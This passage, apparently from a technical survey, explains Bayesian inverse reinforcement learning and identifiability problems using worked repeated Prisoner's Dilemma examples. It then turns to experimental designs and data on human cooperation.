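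Economists had been using the softmax rule for decades, with a different explanation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to work by McFadden in 1973 and Rust in 1987. In those models, people always choose the option they prefer at the time, but each option has some extra appeal that varies from one occasion to the next, which the person can see and the researcher can't. If Ana defects once in ten rounds, Ramachandran and Amir's model treats the defection as an error, whereas the economists' model treats it as what she wanted at that moment.

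### Ten choices and two candidates

Suppose Ben plays tit-for-tat, Ana knows this, γ is 0.9, and β is 1. The researcher assigns a prior probability of one half to each of two hypotheses, that Ana is selfish (λ = 0) and that she values Ben's points as much as her own (λ = 1).

Ben's next move depends only on Ana's last one, so the five states reduce to two situations. He will cooperate if the game is just starting or she has just cooperated, and he will defect if she has just defected.

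For the selfish Ana, the steps are:

- Mutual cooperation in every round is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30.
- If Ben is about to defect, she can cooperate, earn 0 and return to mutual cooperation, which is worth 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27.
- Defecting while Ben cooperates is therefore worth 5 + 0.9 × 27 = 29.3, which is 0.7 less than cooperating.

For the altruistic Ana, mutual cooperation is worth 6 a round and either mixed outcome is worth 5:

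- Mutual cooperation in every round is worth 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60.
- Cooperating when Ben is about to defect is worth 5 + 0.9 × 60 = 59.
- Defecting while Ben cooperates is worth 5 + 0.9 × 59 = 58.1, which is 1.9 less than cooperating.

| Candidate | Ben is about to | Q of cooperating | Q of defecting | Gap | Chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | cooperate | 30 | 29.3 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
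| Altruistic | cooperate | 60 | 58.1 | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| Selfish | defect | 27 | 25.3 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Altruistic | defect | 59 | 55.1 | 3.9 | 0.98 |

Cooperating has the higher Q-value in every row, so it was correct to calculate the values as if Ana would keep cooperating.

Ben was about to cooperate in all ten rounds, so the first two rows apply. A selfish Ana would cooperate ten times in a row with probability 0.67¹⁰, or about 0.018. An altruistic Ana would do so with probability 0.87¹⁰, or about 0.25, which is 14 times as high. Since the priors were equal, the posterior odds that Ana is altruistic are 14 to 1, and the probability has risen from 50% to 93%. This calculation assumes that β and Ana's expectations are known, although they are not.

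Each cooperative choice multiplied the odds in favour of altruism by 1.3. A defection would have divided them by about 2.5, cancelling the evidence from three or four cooperative choices. If Ana had defected once and Ben was about to retaliate, cooperating would have multiplied the odds by only 1.16, because a selfish Ana would also want to restore cooperation. A second defection at that point would have divided the odds by almost 8.

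The odds also depend on how reliably Ben copies Ana. If he departs from tit-for-tat at random in one round out of ten, a selfish Ana gains less from cooperating and her gap falls to 0.26, while an altruistic Ana's gap hardly changes. The same ten choices then favour altruism by about 77 to 1.

### When λ can take any value

Ana may also be partly altruistic. For any λ from 0 upwards, the same steps give a gap of 0.7 + 1.2λ when Ben is about to cooperate. If the prior is uniform between 0 and 1, the researcher can calculate the likelihood at a hundred evenly spaced values of λ and divide each by the total.

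The resulting posterior has a mean of 0.68, and 90% of its probability lies between 0.20 and 0.98. So although the ten choices favour one end of the range over the other by 14 to 1, most values in between remain plausible.

The posterior is also better than a single estimate for some questions, such as whether Ana prefers to cooperate in a final round against a cooperating Ben. She does if λ is above 2/3, which has a posterior probability of 60%, up from 33% before she played. But if the uniform prior runs from 0 to 2, the probability is 92%, up from 67%. Ten cooperative choices are evidence against low values of λ, but they give almost no evidence of how high it is, so the upper limit comes mostly from the prior. A researcher with a record this short should try several priors and report how much the answer changes.

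With more unknowns, calculating the likelihood everywhere soon becomes impractical. A hundred values for each of the ten rewards in the table would make 10²⁰ combinations. Ramachandran and Amir therefore sample from the posterior by a random walk, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. The walk starts at some reward function, and the algorithm repeatedly proposes a small step to a neighbouring one. If the neighbour has a higher posterior probability, the walk moves there. If it has a lower one, the walk moves there with a probability equal to the neighbour's posterior probability divided by the current one's. In Ana's case, a walk at λ = 0.5 would always take a proposed step to 0.75 but would take one to 0.25 only 49% of the time. After enough steps, the share of time the walk has spent in any region approximates that region's posterior probability.

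Each new reward function normally requires new Q-values, and calculating them is the slow part. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, saves work by keeping track of the current optimal policy. As long as a step leaves that policy optimal, the Q-values are a linear function of the rewards, so the algorithm doesn't have to solve the game again. For example, the formula 0.7 + 1.2λ holds for every λ in the range because constant cooperation is always optimal there.

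Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states. They used two imperfect simulated players, one that was still learning and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The inferred rewards were substantially closer to the true ones than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis had less success with PolicyWalk. In their trials, the result depended heavily on where the walk started and improved only slightly on that starting point.

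### One estimate or the whole distribution

Researchers often want a single reward function. Two common choices are the posterior mean and the most probable value, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the posterior mean can misrepresent the player because it averages over reward functions that don't fit the behaviour. Their example has five states in a row, with a small reward at the left end and a large one at the right, and the player always heads right. Under the posterior mean, the best action at the left end was to stay there, even though the prior was centred on the true rewards. The MAP estimate gave the correct action in every state.

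Similarly, suppose the evidence leaves Ana equally likely to have λ = 0 or λ = 1. The mean is 0.5, but in a final round a player with λ = 0.5 would defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector, a pattern that neither λ = 0 nor λ = 1 would produce.

The MAP estimate can also mislead when the record is short, because it may simply equal the upper limit the researcher set for the prior. After Ana's ten choices, it is λ = 1 if the prior stops at 1 and λ = 2 if the prior stops at 2.

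The mean reward is still the right one to use for some purposes. Ramachandran and Amir prove that when a machine must choose one policy under an uncertain reward, the policy that is optimal for the mean reward has the lowest expected loss. The proof covers decisions in the environment where the player was observed. The mean may therefore be a sound basis for acting on Ana's behalf even if it describes her poorly.

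Choi and Kim found their MAP estimates by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the rewards in the direction that raises the posterior fastest. On a grid of 24 by 24 squares with 36 unknown rewards, the resulting policy fell short of the best possible by 0.16, compared with 2.21 for the posterior mean from sampling. With 144 unknowns the two methods were close, at 0.45 for MAP and 0.54 for the posterior mean. They report no sampling result for 576 unknowns.

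### Inferring carelessness as well as values

The worked example assumed that β was 1, but a researcher cannot directly observe how careful Ana is. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis therefore infer β together with the reward. Their sampler draws a reward function from its prior and a β from a gamma distribution, then calculates the softmax policy they imply and the probability of the observed choices under that policy. It accepts or rejects the draw by comparing this probability with that of the previous draw. The output is a joint distribution over the player's reward function and β.

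This lowers the odds that Ana is altruistic, because a selfish Ana who chooses carefully would also cooperate ten times in a row. In their tests, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis used a prior for β that has a mean of 1 but allows much higher values. With that prior, Ana's ten choices favour altruism by about 5 to 1 instead of 14 to 1.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested their method on random decision problems and mazes, with simulated players who followed the softmax rule. They used the inferred reward to calculate a new policy, then scored it by the player's true reward function. This policy did better than the player's own, even when the player was already close to optimal. Ng and Russell's algorithm and PolicyWalk generally failed to improve on the player. However, the simulated players made the kind of errors that the method assumes, and real people may not.

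Bayesian inference can estimate the discount factor in the same way as the other unknowns. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis mention promising preliminary results from doing so but give no details. Estimating it would be valuable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because patience and altruism can produce the same cooperation.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, avoid the softmax rule because they consider it hard to justify. They find it more natural to specify how close to optimal the player is likely to be. They first infer a distribution over policies directly from the choices, then give more weight to reward functions under which those policies are close to optimal. For Ana, the first step would be to estimate her chance of cooperating in each state. Villin and Dimitrakakis extended this idea to several players and report that it recovered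 rewards significantly better than methods that assume a particular kind of rationality.

### Learning from many players

An experiment usually has dozens or hundreds of players, each with a short record. A hierarchical model gives each player her own λ, drawn from a population distribution whose mean and spread are also unknown. The researcher puts priors on the mean and spread and infers them together with the players' λs. Treating all the players as one person would hide their differences, and analysing each alone would ignore what the others' play shows about people in general.

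The prior then comes from the data. If the other players' records suggest that only one person in ten is altruistic, Ana's prior odds of being altruistic are 1 to 9. Her ten choices raise those odds to about 1.6 to 1, a probability of 61%, whereas even prior odds would give 93%. With a hundred rounds of varied play, her own choices would count for much more relative to the other players' records.

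Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested a hierarchical model on random decision problems, with 50 observed moves for each simulated player. It led to better policies than a flat model that gave everyone the same reward function. Its advantage grew as they added players, while the flat model slowly got worse. They suggest using the method to analyse people's motives in behavioural experiments, and a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma played by people is one such experiment.

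*Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) objects that inference in their model is intractable even for toy problems. That is true of exact inference when every state has its own reward and the population distribution can take almost any form. Sampling should be manageable with one or two numbers per player and a simple population distribution, because the game has only five states.

The shape of the population distribution still matters. If people fall into a selfish group and an altruistic group, a single bell curve would pull the estimates of everyone's preferences towards the middle, where few people's preferences lie. The same paper describes a later method by Choi and Kim that sorts records into clusters and infers the number of clusters from the data.

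### Approximating the posterior in larger problems

Sampling is slow when there are many unknown rewards. Variational inference replaces it with optimisation. The researcher picks a convenient family of distributions, such as normal distributions, and adjusts the means, variances and correlations to match the posterior as closely as possible.

The most recent methods also reverse the order of the calculation. Going from rewards to Q-values means solving the whole decision problem, but going back takes one step:

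r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · (expected value of the best action in the next state)

For the selfish Ana, defecting on a cooperating Ben has a Q-value of 29.3 and leads to a situation with a value of 27, so the reward is 29.3 − 0.9 × 27 = 5, as it should be. A sampler can therefore sample possible Q-values and calculate the rewards from them. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced ValueWalk, a sampler that works this way and scales better than PolicyWalk.

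In August 2026, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues combined the two ideas in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, QVIRL, fits a joint normal distribution to the Q-values. The fitting objective favours distributions that make the observed choices probable and penalises those that imply rewards far from the prior. The value of the best action is not normally distributed, because it is the maximum of normally distributed quantities. QVIRL approximates it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. With only two actions, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, this mean and variance have exact formulas.

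QVIRL was tested on 100 random grids of 64 squares, each with its own reward, using only 25 observed moves per grid. ValueWalk supplied the reference posterior. A good 90% interval should contain the true reward about 90% of the time. QVIRL's intervals contained it about 90% of the time and ValueWalk's 89%, but those from AVRIL, a variational method Chan and van der Schaar published in 2021, contained it only 52% of the time. AVRIL keeps a single estimate of the Q-values instead of a distribution, which makes it overconfident about the rewards.

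The difference also showed in the policies. On a scale where random play scores 0 and optimal play scores 100, policies based on the mean reward scored 75 with ValueWalk, 71 with QVIRL and −22 with AVRIL. QVIRL also learned two Atari games from screen images and did about as well as IQ-Learn, a leading imitation method that produces no posterior. QVIRL scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, while IQ-Learn scored 20.0 and 740.

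A researcher studying the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't need QVIRL, since a grid or a simple sampler can handle five states. QVIRL becomes useful when a player's state includes a long history, or when the study uses a cooperative video game with thousands of situations. The 52% figure is relevant to any study, though, because an approximate posterior can look precise and be wrong about half the time. The method is therefore worth testing on simulated players whose rewards are known.

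### The maximum-entropy alternative

Many applications of inverse reinforcement learning use a method that Ziebart and colleagues developed in 2008 and 2010. The researcher lists features of the outcomes, such as Ana's points and Ben's points, and considers all the policies that would produce the same average totals as the record. The method then picks the most random of these policies, the one with the highest entropy, to avoid assuming anything about the player beyond what is needed to match those totals.

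Rawat and Rust explain that the maximum-entropy method also produces a softmax policy, and that its feature weights are the ones that make the observed choices most probable. Ramachandran and Amir, however, calculate Q-values as if the player will choose perfectly from the next round on, even though in the model she still makes errors. The maximum-entropy method uses "soft" Q-values, which account for the randomness in her later choices. In Ana's example, this raises the selfish gap from 0.7 to 0.88 and the altruistic one from 1.9 to 2.0, so her ten choices favour altruism by 9 to 1 instead of 14 to 1. Soft values are more consistent, and Bayesian inference can use them too.

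The more important difference is that the maximum-entropy method normally returns one set of weights. Choi and Kim show that it is equivalent to a MAP estimate with a uniform prior. For a player as consistent as Ana, the best-fitting λ is infinite. She gave Ben as many points as anyone can give a tit-for-tat player, whereas a softmax player always has some chance of defecting, so the model's average approaches hers as λ grows but never reaches it. A prior that makes extreme values improbable keeps the estimate finite, and the posterior shows how uncertain the remaining values are.

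The maximum-entropy method is easier to compute than Bayesian inference. With linear rewards, its objective has a single maximum, while a Bayesian sampler must visit thousands of reward functions and the researcher must check that it has explored enough of them. In a game this small, the extra computing hardly matters. Trying fifty values of λ and twenty of γ means solving a five-state problem only a thousand times. Varying β requires no further solutions, because with Ramachandran and Amir's Q-values it enters only after the game has been solved. Choosing and defending a prior for each unknown is a greater burden, and with ten choices per player, those priors can determine the result.

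## Can play ever pin down the reward?

A longer record makes the prior matter less, but only for choosing between reward functions that predict different play. If two reward functions give Ana the same chance of cooperating in every state, their likelihoods are equal however long she plays, so the odds between them stay equal to the prior odds. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would single it out. Ana's reward function is not identifiable from play against a single tit-for-tat partner, even if the researcher knows the right formula for her preferences and is missing only the numbers in it.

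### A careful egoist and a careless altruist

Under the softmax rule, Ana's chance of cooperating depends only on β times the gap between her Q-values, so doubling all her rewards and halving β doesn't change her behavior. The altruism formula prevents this rescaling by fixing the value of each of her own points at 1, but a change in β can still offset a change in λ.

In the worked example (tit-for-tat Ben, γ = 0.9), cooperating after mutual cooperation was worth 0.7 more than defecting if Ana was selfish and 1.9 more if she was altruistic. A selfish Ana with a β of about 2.7 (1.9 divided by 0.7) cooperates in that situation 87% of the time, as often as an altruistic Ana with a β of 1, so we cannot distinguish the two from their choices after mutual cooperation, however many rounds we observe.

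The rounds after Ana's own defections help a little. The gap there is 1.7 for the careful egoist and 3.9 for the careless altruist, so the egoist would defect again in 1% of cases and the altruist in 2%. If Ana is the altruist, the researcher needs on average nearly 600 such cases before the odds reach 10 to 1 in favour of that explanation. Such cases make up about 12% of rounds, so the game would have to last about 5,000 rounds.

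### Patience as a third unknown

If the researcher doesn't know γ either, even 5,000 rounds are useless. For any Ana who does best by always cooperating with a tit-for-tat Ben, the two gaps are:

- 3γ − 2 + λ(3 − 2γ) when Ben is about to cooperate
- 3γ − 1 + λ(4 − 2γ) when Ben is about to defect

The record reveals two numbers, β times each gap, and the researcher wants three. Many combinations fit exactly, including these:

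| λ | γ | β | Cooperates when Ben is about to cooperate | Cooperates when Ben is about to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 67% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0.775 | 0.67 | 67% | 85% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 67% | 85% |

The first row describes a patient egoist, and the last describes a full altruist who hardly looks ahead and makes more mistakes. The researcher could rule out the last two rows by setting γ to the announced chance of another round, but only if Ana weighs future rounds by that probability.

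### A partner who always defects

Suppose Ana next plays a partner who she knows will defect in every round. Nothing she does changes his later moves, so γ doesn't affect her choice. Cooperating loses her 1 point and gives him 4, so the gap is 4λ − 1, which is −1 for the selfish Ana and +3 for the altruistic Ana. With a β of 1, they cooperate 27% and 95% of the time. Changing β moves these figures closer to 50% or further away, but for any positive β the selfish Ana stays below 50% and the altruistic Ana above it.

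The evidence also builds up much faster. With β known to be 1, one cooperative choice multiplies the odds of altruism by 3.5, compared with 1.3 against a tit-for-tat player who was about to cooperate. One defection divides the odds by 15, compared with 2.5 against that player.

A researcher can identify all three unknowns by observing play against both partners. The second gap against tit-for-tat exceeds the first by 1 + λ, whatever γ is. Dividing the gap against the constant defector by that difference gives (4λ − 1)/(1 + λ), which doesn't contain β. Because this ratio increases with λ, it determines λ, and the researcher can then solve for β and γ. The three players in the table looked identical, but they would cooperate with the constant defector 27%, 66% and 82% of the time.

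This depends on Ana knowing how her partner plays. If a selfish Ana with a β of 1 still believes the defector is playing tit-for-tat, she will try to restore cooperation 85% of the time and look kind. The experimenter could tell her that the partner is a program with a fixed rule, but then her cooperation benefits nobody unless a real person collects the program's points.

Beliefs cause the same trouble in ordinary play. The gap after mutual cooperation is 0.7 both for a selfish Ana who expects tit-for-tat and for an Ana with λ = 0.9 who thinks Ben will cooperate whatever she does. Economists usually assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and it is especially strong here because Ana may never have seen how Ben responds to defection.

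They also describe a study that worked in the other direction, from reward to beliefs. Anderson and colleagues could infer what professional tennis players believed about their own serves because the reward was clear: 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, researchers are trying to infer the reward, so they have to learn the beliefs another way, for instance by asking players what they expect.

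### Feelings that cancel out

The altruism formula has one number. If the researcher instead allows any table of rewards, a further ambiguity appears. Choose a number φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and add this to the reward:

γ · (expected φ of the next state) − φ(s)

Every Q-value in state s then falls by φ(s). Since both actions' Q-values fall by the same amount, the gap between them doesn't change, and neither do Ana's choices. Rawat and Rust credit this result, potential-based reward shaping, to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues.

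For example, suppose Ana cares about her own points but also feels discomfort worth 2.7 points whenever she defects, followed by relief worth 3 points in the next round. With γ = 0.9, the relief is worth 2.7 points to her when she chooses, so the two feelings cancel and she plays exactly like a selfish Ana. If the experimenter then announces that the next round is the last, defecting in that round will bring no relief. The discomfort outweighs the 2 points she could gain by defecting on Ben, so she prefers to cooperate where the selfish Ana would defect.

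Giving Ana a new partner doesn't help identify the reward here, because the potential depends only on her own last move, which she controls whoever she is playing. The feelings therefore cancel against a constant defector as well as against tit-for-tat. Changing the length of the game does help. If γ drops to 0.5, the relief is worth only 1.5 at the time she defects, so the feelings produce a net loss of 1.2 for each defection.

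This is an odd preference, and a sensible prior would give it little weight. But the underlying problem is general, because a table for five states and two actions has ten rewards, while Ana's strategy has only five probabilities. Economists often supply the five missing values by assuming they know the reward for one "anchor action" in each state, which determines the other rewards exactly. Rawat and Rust warn that this is "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor still produces a perfect fit.

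Suppose Ana has λ = 1 and β = 1, and the researcher assumes that defecting is worth only the points it earns her. This is correct when Ben cooperates, because he then gets nothing, but mutual defection is worth 2 to her, not 1. The researcher's table still reproduces all her choices against tit-for-tat, but it gives mutual cooperation a value of 5.1 instead of 6. So it predicts that she will cooperate 52% of the time in a final round if Ben cooperates, when she will actually do so 73% of the time.

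Rawat and Rust point to recent proofs that certain forecasts are the same under every reward function that fits the data. For example, suppose the experimenter pays a small bonus for cooperating, without changing Ben's strategy or the length of the game. The selfish Ana and the Ana whose feelings cancel out would respond identically, so the researcher can predict the response without knowing which of them is playing.

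### One set of rewards, several equilibria

The analysis so far treats Ben as part of Ana's environment. To model both players as strategic, a researcher has to choose a solution concept, which defines rational play for all players together. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) lists the concepts used by earlier methods. Some methods assume a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Others assume a correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate on a shared signal, or an equilibrium in which players respond to each other with some random error.

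None of these concepts identifies which game produced the behaviour. Fu and colleagues showed this with Chicken, where two drivers head for the same crossing and each can swerve or go straight. In the observed equilibrium, the first driver swerved and the second went straight. Their algorithm returned a game in which the first driver prefers swerving (0.255 against −0.245) and the second prefers going straight (0.267 against −0.233), whatever the other does. This game fits the behaviour perfectly but contains no conflict between the drivers. It also predicts that the second driver would go straight at someone who never swerves, which loses 10 points in the real game.

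Repetition adds the opposite problem, because one pair of reward functions can support many equilibria. If Ana and Ben are both selfish and γ is 0.9, it is an equilibrium for both to always defect, and also for both to play grim trigger. A researcher whose algorithm finds only permanent defection will read mutual cooperation as a sign of altruism, while one whose algorithm finds only grim trigger will read mutual defection as a sign of spite or impatience.

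Treating the partner as part of the environment avoids the choice between equilibria, since Ana only has to respond well to the strategy Ben actually uses. Fu and colleagues do this for each player in turn. They prove that the observed play is then an approximate equilibrium of the inferred rewards, but they think a good reward function should also correctly reflect what the player can achieve against opponents she hasn't met. They write that the natural way to get one is to watch the same player against different opponents.

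They tested the simpler remedy of allowing fewer reward functions. In a simulated auction with four bidders, they inferred one bidder's reward and then had that bidder compete against rivals who valued the item less. The best possible average payoff in the new auction was 0.464. The bidder earned 0.458 when its reward was modeled by one number, its valuation. It earned 0.366 when the reward was modeled by a neural network that could represent almost any reward, which was no better than the 0.386 from repeating the old bidding strategy. The one-number model had an advantage because the simulated bidders did differ only in their valuations. A single λ would do as well in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if one number could also capture how people's motives differ.

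### Watching people in several pairs

Villin and Dimitrakakis worked out what a researcher gains from changing a player's partners when the partners' preferences are also unknown. Each player has an intrinsic reward, which depends on the state and the player's own action, and an altruism level λ. The player maximises the intrinsic reward plus λ times the average intrinsic reward of the others. Ana's points depend on both players' moves, so in this framework they have to enter the reward through the next state, which records both moves.

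They show that watching a single group leaves the intrinsic rewards ambiguous up to potential shaping, even if the researcher knows everyone's λ. Watching Ana in a second group, with λ still known, can remove the part of the ambiguity that affects her choice between actions. If she is selfish, only a constant remains ambiguous. If she isn't, part of what looks like her own preference for a state might be the preference of someone she cares about, so the researcher must also determine the other players' rewards.

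The main theorem covers the case where λ is unknown. If everyone appears in two groups and the groups differ enough, the researcher can recover each λ exactly and each intrinsic reward up to a constant. For a two-player game this takes three people, observed in all three pairs. Someone's intrinsic reward would have to change to offset a wrong λ for Ana, and a change that works in one pair fails in another because the partner there has different tastes and behaves differently.

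Villin and Dimitrakakis make "differ enough" precise with a condition on the rank of a matrix that combines the transition probabilities Ana faces in her two groups. The condition requires that any change to her rewards that would go unnoticed in one group show up in the other, unless it only adds a constant. They admit that this is hard to verify in practice.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the condition fails for every pair of partners. The state has to include Ana's last move because partners such as tit-for-tat react to it. A potential that depends only on that move, like the one behind her discomfort and relief, has the same effect whoever she plays. So the theorem gives no guarantee if her intrinsic reward can be any table. A researcher can avoid this problem by tying the intrinsic reward to points, as the altruism formula does, or by also varying the length of the game.

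The theorem assumes the researcher knows β and the players' exact strategies, and that those strategies form a quantal response equilibrium. For finite records, Villin and Dimitrakakis offer two Bayesian methods. The first draws candidate values for all the rewards and altruism levels, computes the equilibrium they imply and calculates how probable the observed moves are under it, averaging over β. Computing so many equilibria is slow. The second method, like Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's, infers the strategies first, then gives more probability to rewards under which those strategies are close to an equilibrium.

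They tried two measures of closeness. One is the most any player could gain by switching strategy. The other, the "policy stability gap", is the distance between each player's strategy and a softmax response to the other players' strategies. The second takes less computation because it requires only the Q-values of the strategies already inferred.

The methods were tested on randomly generated three-player games with 512 states, with the players drawn from a pool of four. The table gives the errors in the inferred altruism levels, on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

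| Method | Several groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies first, policy stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Strategies first, gain from switching | 0.392 | 1.431 |

All the methods had the same total amount of data, so the improvement came from the variety of groups. The direct method did surprisingly well with one group, perhaps because the simulated players followed exactly the equilibrium model it assumes. It was less reliable in four-player games, where its errors grew with more data.

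A second test used a simulated kitchen with three chefs, two of whom worked each shift. None was altruistic, and most were mildly spiteful, with λ between −0.25 and 0. Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred the chefs' rewards and used them to build an artificial partner with a chosen level of altruism. Their error in the inferred altruism was 0.008 with all three pairs and 0.076 with one. MAMQL, an existing method that used one pair, scored 0.080, so on this measure the extra pairs mattered more than the algorithm. Partners built from MAMQL's rewards didn't become more useful to the chef as their intended altruism rose, and sometimes became less useful, because MAMQL had inferred the chef's rewards incorrectly.

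Both tests used simulated players, not people. These players knew one another's intrinsic rewards and were equally altruistic towards everybody, whereas real players may be more altruistic towards some people than others.

### Is the equilibrium unique?

Villin and Dimitrakakis state that each set of rewards has only one quantal response equilibrium, citing a 2021 paper by Leonardos and colleagues on competition between agents. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a counterexample when both players are selfish, γ = 0.9 and β = 10.

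In one equilibrium, both players ignore the past and defect, except that each cooperates by mistake about once in 22,000 rounds. Since neither player's move affects the future, defecting is always worth about 1 point more than cooperating, and with β = 10 the softmax rule gives that rate of mistakes.

In another, both players cooperate in the opening round and after mutual cooperation, and defect otherwise. Cooperating with a cooperator is worth about 30 points and defecting about 14, so cooperation almost never breaks down. After any other outcome, defecting is again worth about 1 point more than cooperating. Both pairs of strategies meet the definition with the same rewards.

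How much multiple equilibria matter depends on the use. The direct method needs a single equilibrium for each candidate reward, and its answer could depend on which one its solver finds. The stability-gap method is safer because it only checks whether the observed strategies are good responses to each other. The identifiability proofs also start from observed strategies, so they don't seem to need a unique equilibrium. Predicting how two new players will behave does need one, because even a researcher who knew for certain that both were selfish and patient couldn't say whether they would end up cooperating or defecting.

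### Values or bad planning?

Every method so far assumes that Ana is trying, however carelessly, to get what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split behaviour into a reward function and a planner (whatever process turns values into choices) and proved that behaviour alone never determines the split.

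Suppose Ana wants points and is fairly good at getting them. She would make the same moves if she wanted to lose points and consistently picked the action that served this wish worst. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper singled out this kind of pair, in which both the reward and the planner, which turns the reward into moves, are the reverse of the true ones. Having Ana play a constant defector, changing the payoffs or shortening the game can't rule it out, because the two reversals always cancel. Another pair that always fits gives Ana no values and treats her whole strategy as a habit built into the planner.

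Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Reversing both the reward and the planning adds two minus signs, which hardly makes an explanation more complicated. Real human planning is also full of quirks, so the true pair of reward and planning may take longer to describe than a false one. They conclude that the researcher has to add "normative" assumptions, which observation alone can't supply.

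One possible reply is that the same argument would also count against physics. Physicists split what they observe into laws and starting conditions, and they seem to do well enough by preferring simple splits, though countless strange ones would fit. But the comparison helps only if people have something like a reward function in their heads that a simple description could capture, which is far from certain.

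A more practical reply is to accept the theorem and ask how much has to be assumed. For Ana, we can exclude the reversed pair by assuming that, other things being equal, she prefers more points to fewer, and that she chooses better actions more often than worse ones. Few people would object to either assumption. If the aim is only to predict her moves, the reversed pair does no harm, because it makes the same predictions. It becomes dangerous when a machine acts for her, because a machine that adopted the reversed reward would help her lose.

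In this game, ordinary mistakes about the planner are probably more dangerous than perverse ones, because their results look reasonable. Suppose Ana is moderately kind (λ = 0.5) but short-sighted (γ = 0.5), and β is 1. Against a tit-for-tat Ben who is about to cooperate, her gap is 0.5. A researcher who assumes that γ is 0.9 will infer from those rounds that Ana is mildly spiteful (λ = −0.17). More rounds of the same kind make this estimate more precise but no more accurate. The rounds after her own defections would give λ = 0.14, and the difference between the two estimates is a sign that the model is wrong.

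Smaller errors also matter. If Ana is selfish and allows for her own future slips, her gap after mutual cooperation is 0.88. She looks like someone with λ = 0.15 to a researcher who uses Ramachandran and Amir's Q-values, which ignore those slips.

Rawat and Rust note that there is little work on inferring the rewards of people who plan imperfectly, or on distinguishing poor planning from mistaken beliefs. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume less about the players in their second method, requiring only that play be close to an equilibrium. But they say it is unclear whether their measures of closeness capture the way people are irrational.

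### What an experimenter should vary

First, the same person should play against several partners with very different strategies, all of which she understands. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that, with finite data, the error in the inferred reward depends on how different the environments are. Tit-for-tat differs much more from constant defection than from a version of tit-for-tat that makes an occasional mistake.

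Changing the payoffs helps only if their proportions change. Doubling all of them doubles every gap, which has the same effect as doubling β, so the careful egoist and the careless altruist would still match. A better choice is to change P, the payoff for mutual defection, while Ana plays a constant defector:

| P | Cooperating costs Ana | Her partner gains | She cooperates more often than not if λ is above |
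|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

If Ana mostly cooperates when P is 1 and mostly defects when P is 2, her λ lies between 0.25 and 0.67. The researcher can conclude this without knowing β or γ.

Changing the expected length of the game separates altruism from patience. When the chance of another round falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and Ben plays tit-for-tat, a selfish Ana with a β of 1 reduces her cooperation rate from 67% to 42%, provided she takes the new chance into account. An altruist with the same β reduces hers only from 87% to 82%. An announced final round separates the two more sharply because there is no future to consider. It also reveals feelings whose effects would otherwise cancel out. If Ana expects Ben to cooperate in that round, she cooperates 12% of the time if selfish and 73% if altruistic. Each game has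 only one final round, though, so the experimenter needs many short games rather than one long one.

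## What strategies do people use in the repeated game?

Economists have varied payoffs, partners and game lengths in experiments for decades, mostly to test the theory of repeated games. The results show how cooperation responds to each change, and researchers have developed several ways to infer players' strategies from the same data. Any reward function a researcher proposes has to account for the strategies people play, although a strategy is not itself a reward function.

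### The standard experiment

In most recent experiments, students sit at separate computers and play anonymously for real money. After each round, the game continues with a probability that everyone knows. When a game ends, the players get new partners and start again. Economists call each of these games a supergame, and a session usually contains seven to twenty of them.

Rematching lets researchers see how the same person plays with different partners. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó also ran games of fixed length for comparison and found that the prospect of further rounds significantly reduced opportunistic play.

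The design works only if players understand the continuation rule. Someone who feels that a long game is due to end will use a lower γ than the experimenter announced. Engle-Warnick, McCausland and Miller (2004), in *The Ghost in the Machine*, therefore quizzed their students in Montreal on the chances out of ten that a game would continue after 1, 5, 10 or 100 rounds. The answer was eight each time, and nobody could start until everyone had got it right.

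Many experimenters pay players for only some of the games, so that a player who has already won a lot still has a reason to take the next game seriously. Engle-Warnick and colleagues paid for five of twenty games, chosen at random. Anwar and Georgalos (2026) paid for one of seven in *Playing Against the Machine*.

### How often people cooperate

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) combines data from several earlier experiments with new data from 240 people. All the experiments used T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, but varied the payoff for mutual cooperation (R) and the chance of another round. The table shows how often people cooperated, averaged over all rounds and games.

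| Chance of another round | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 21% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 19% | 60% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 36% | 80% | 89% |
| 0.95 | 52% | 83% | 88% |

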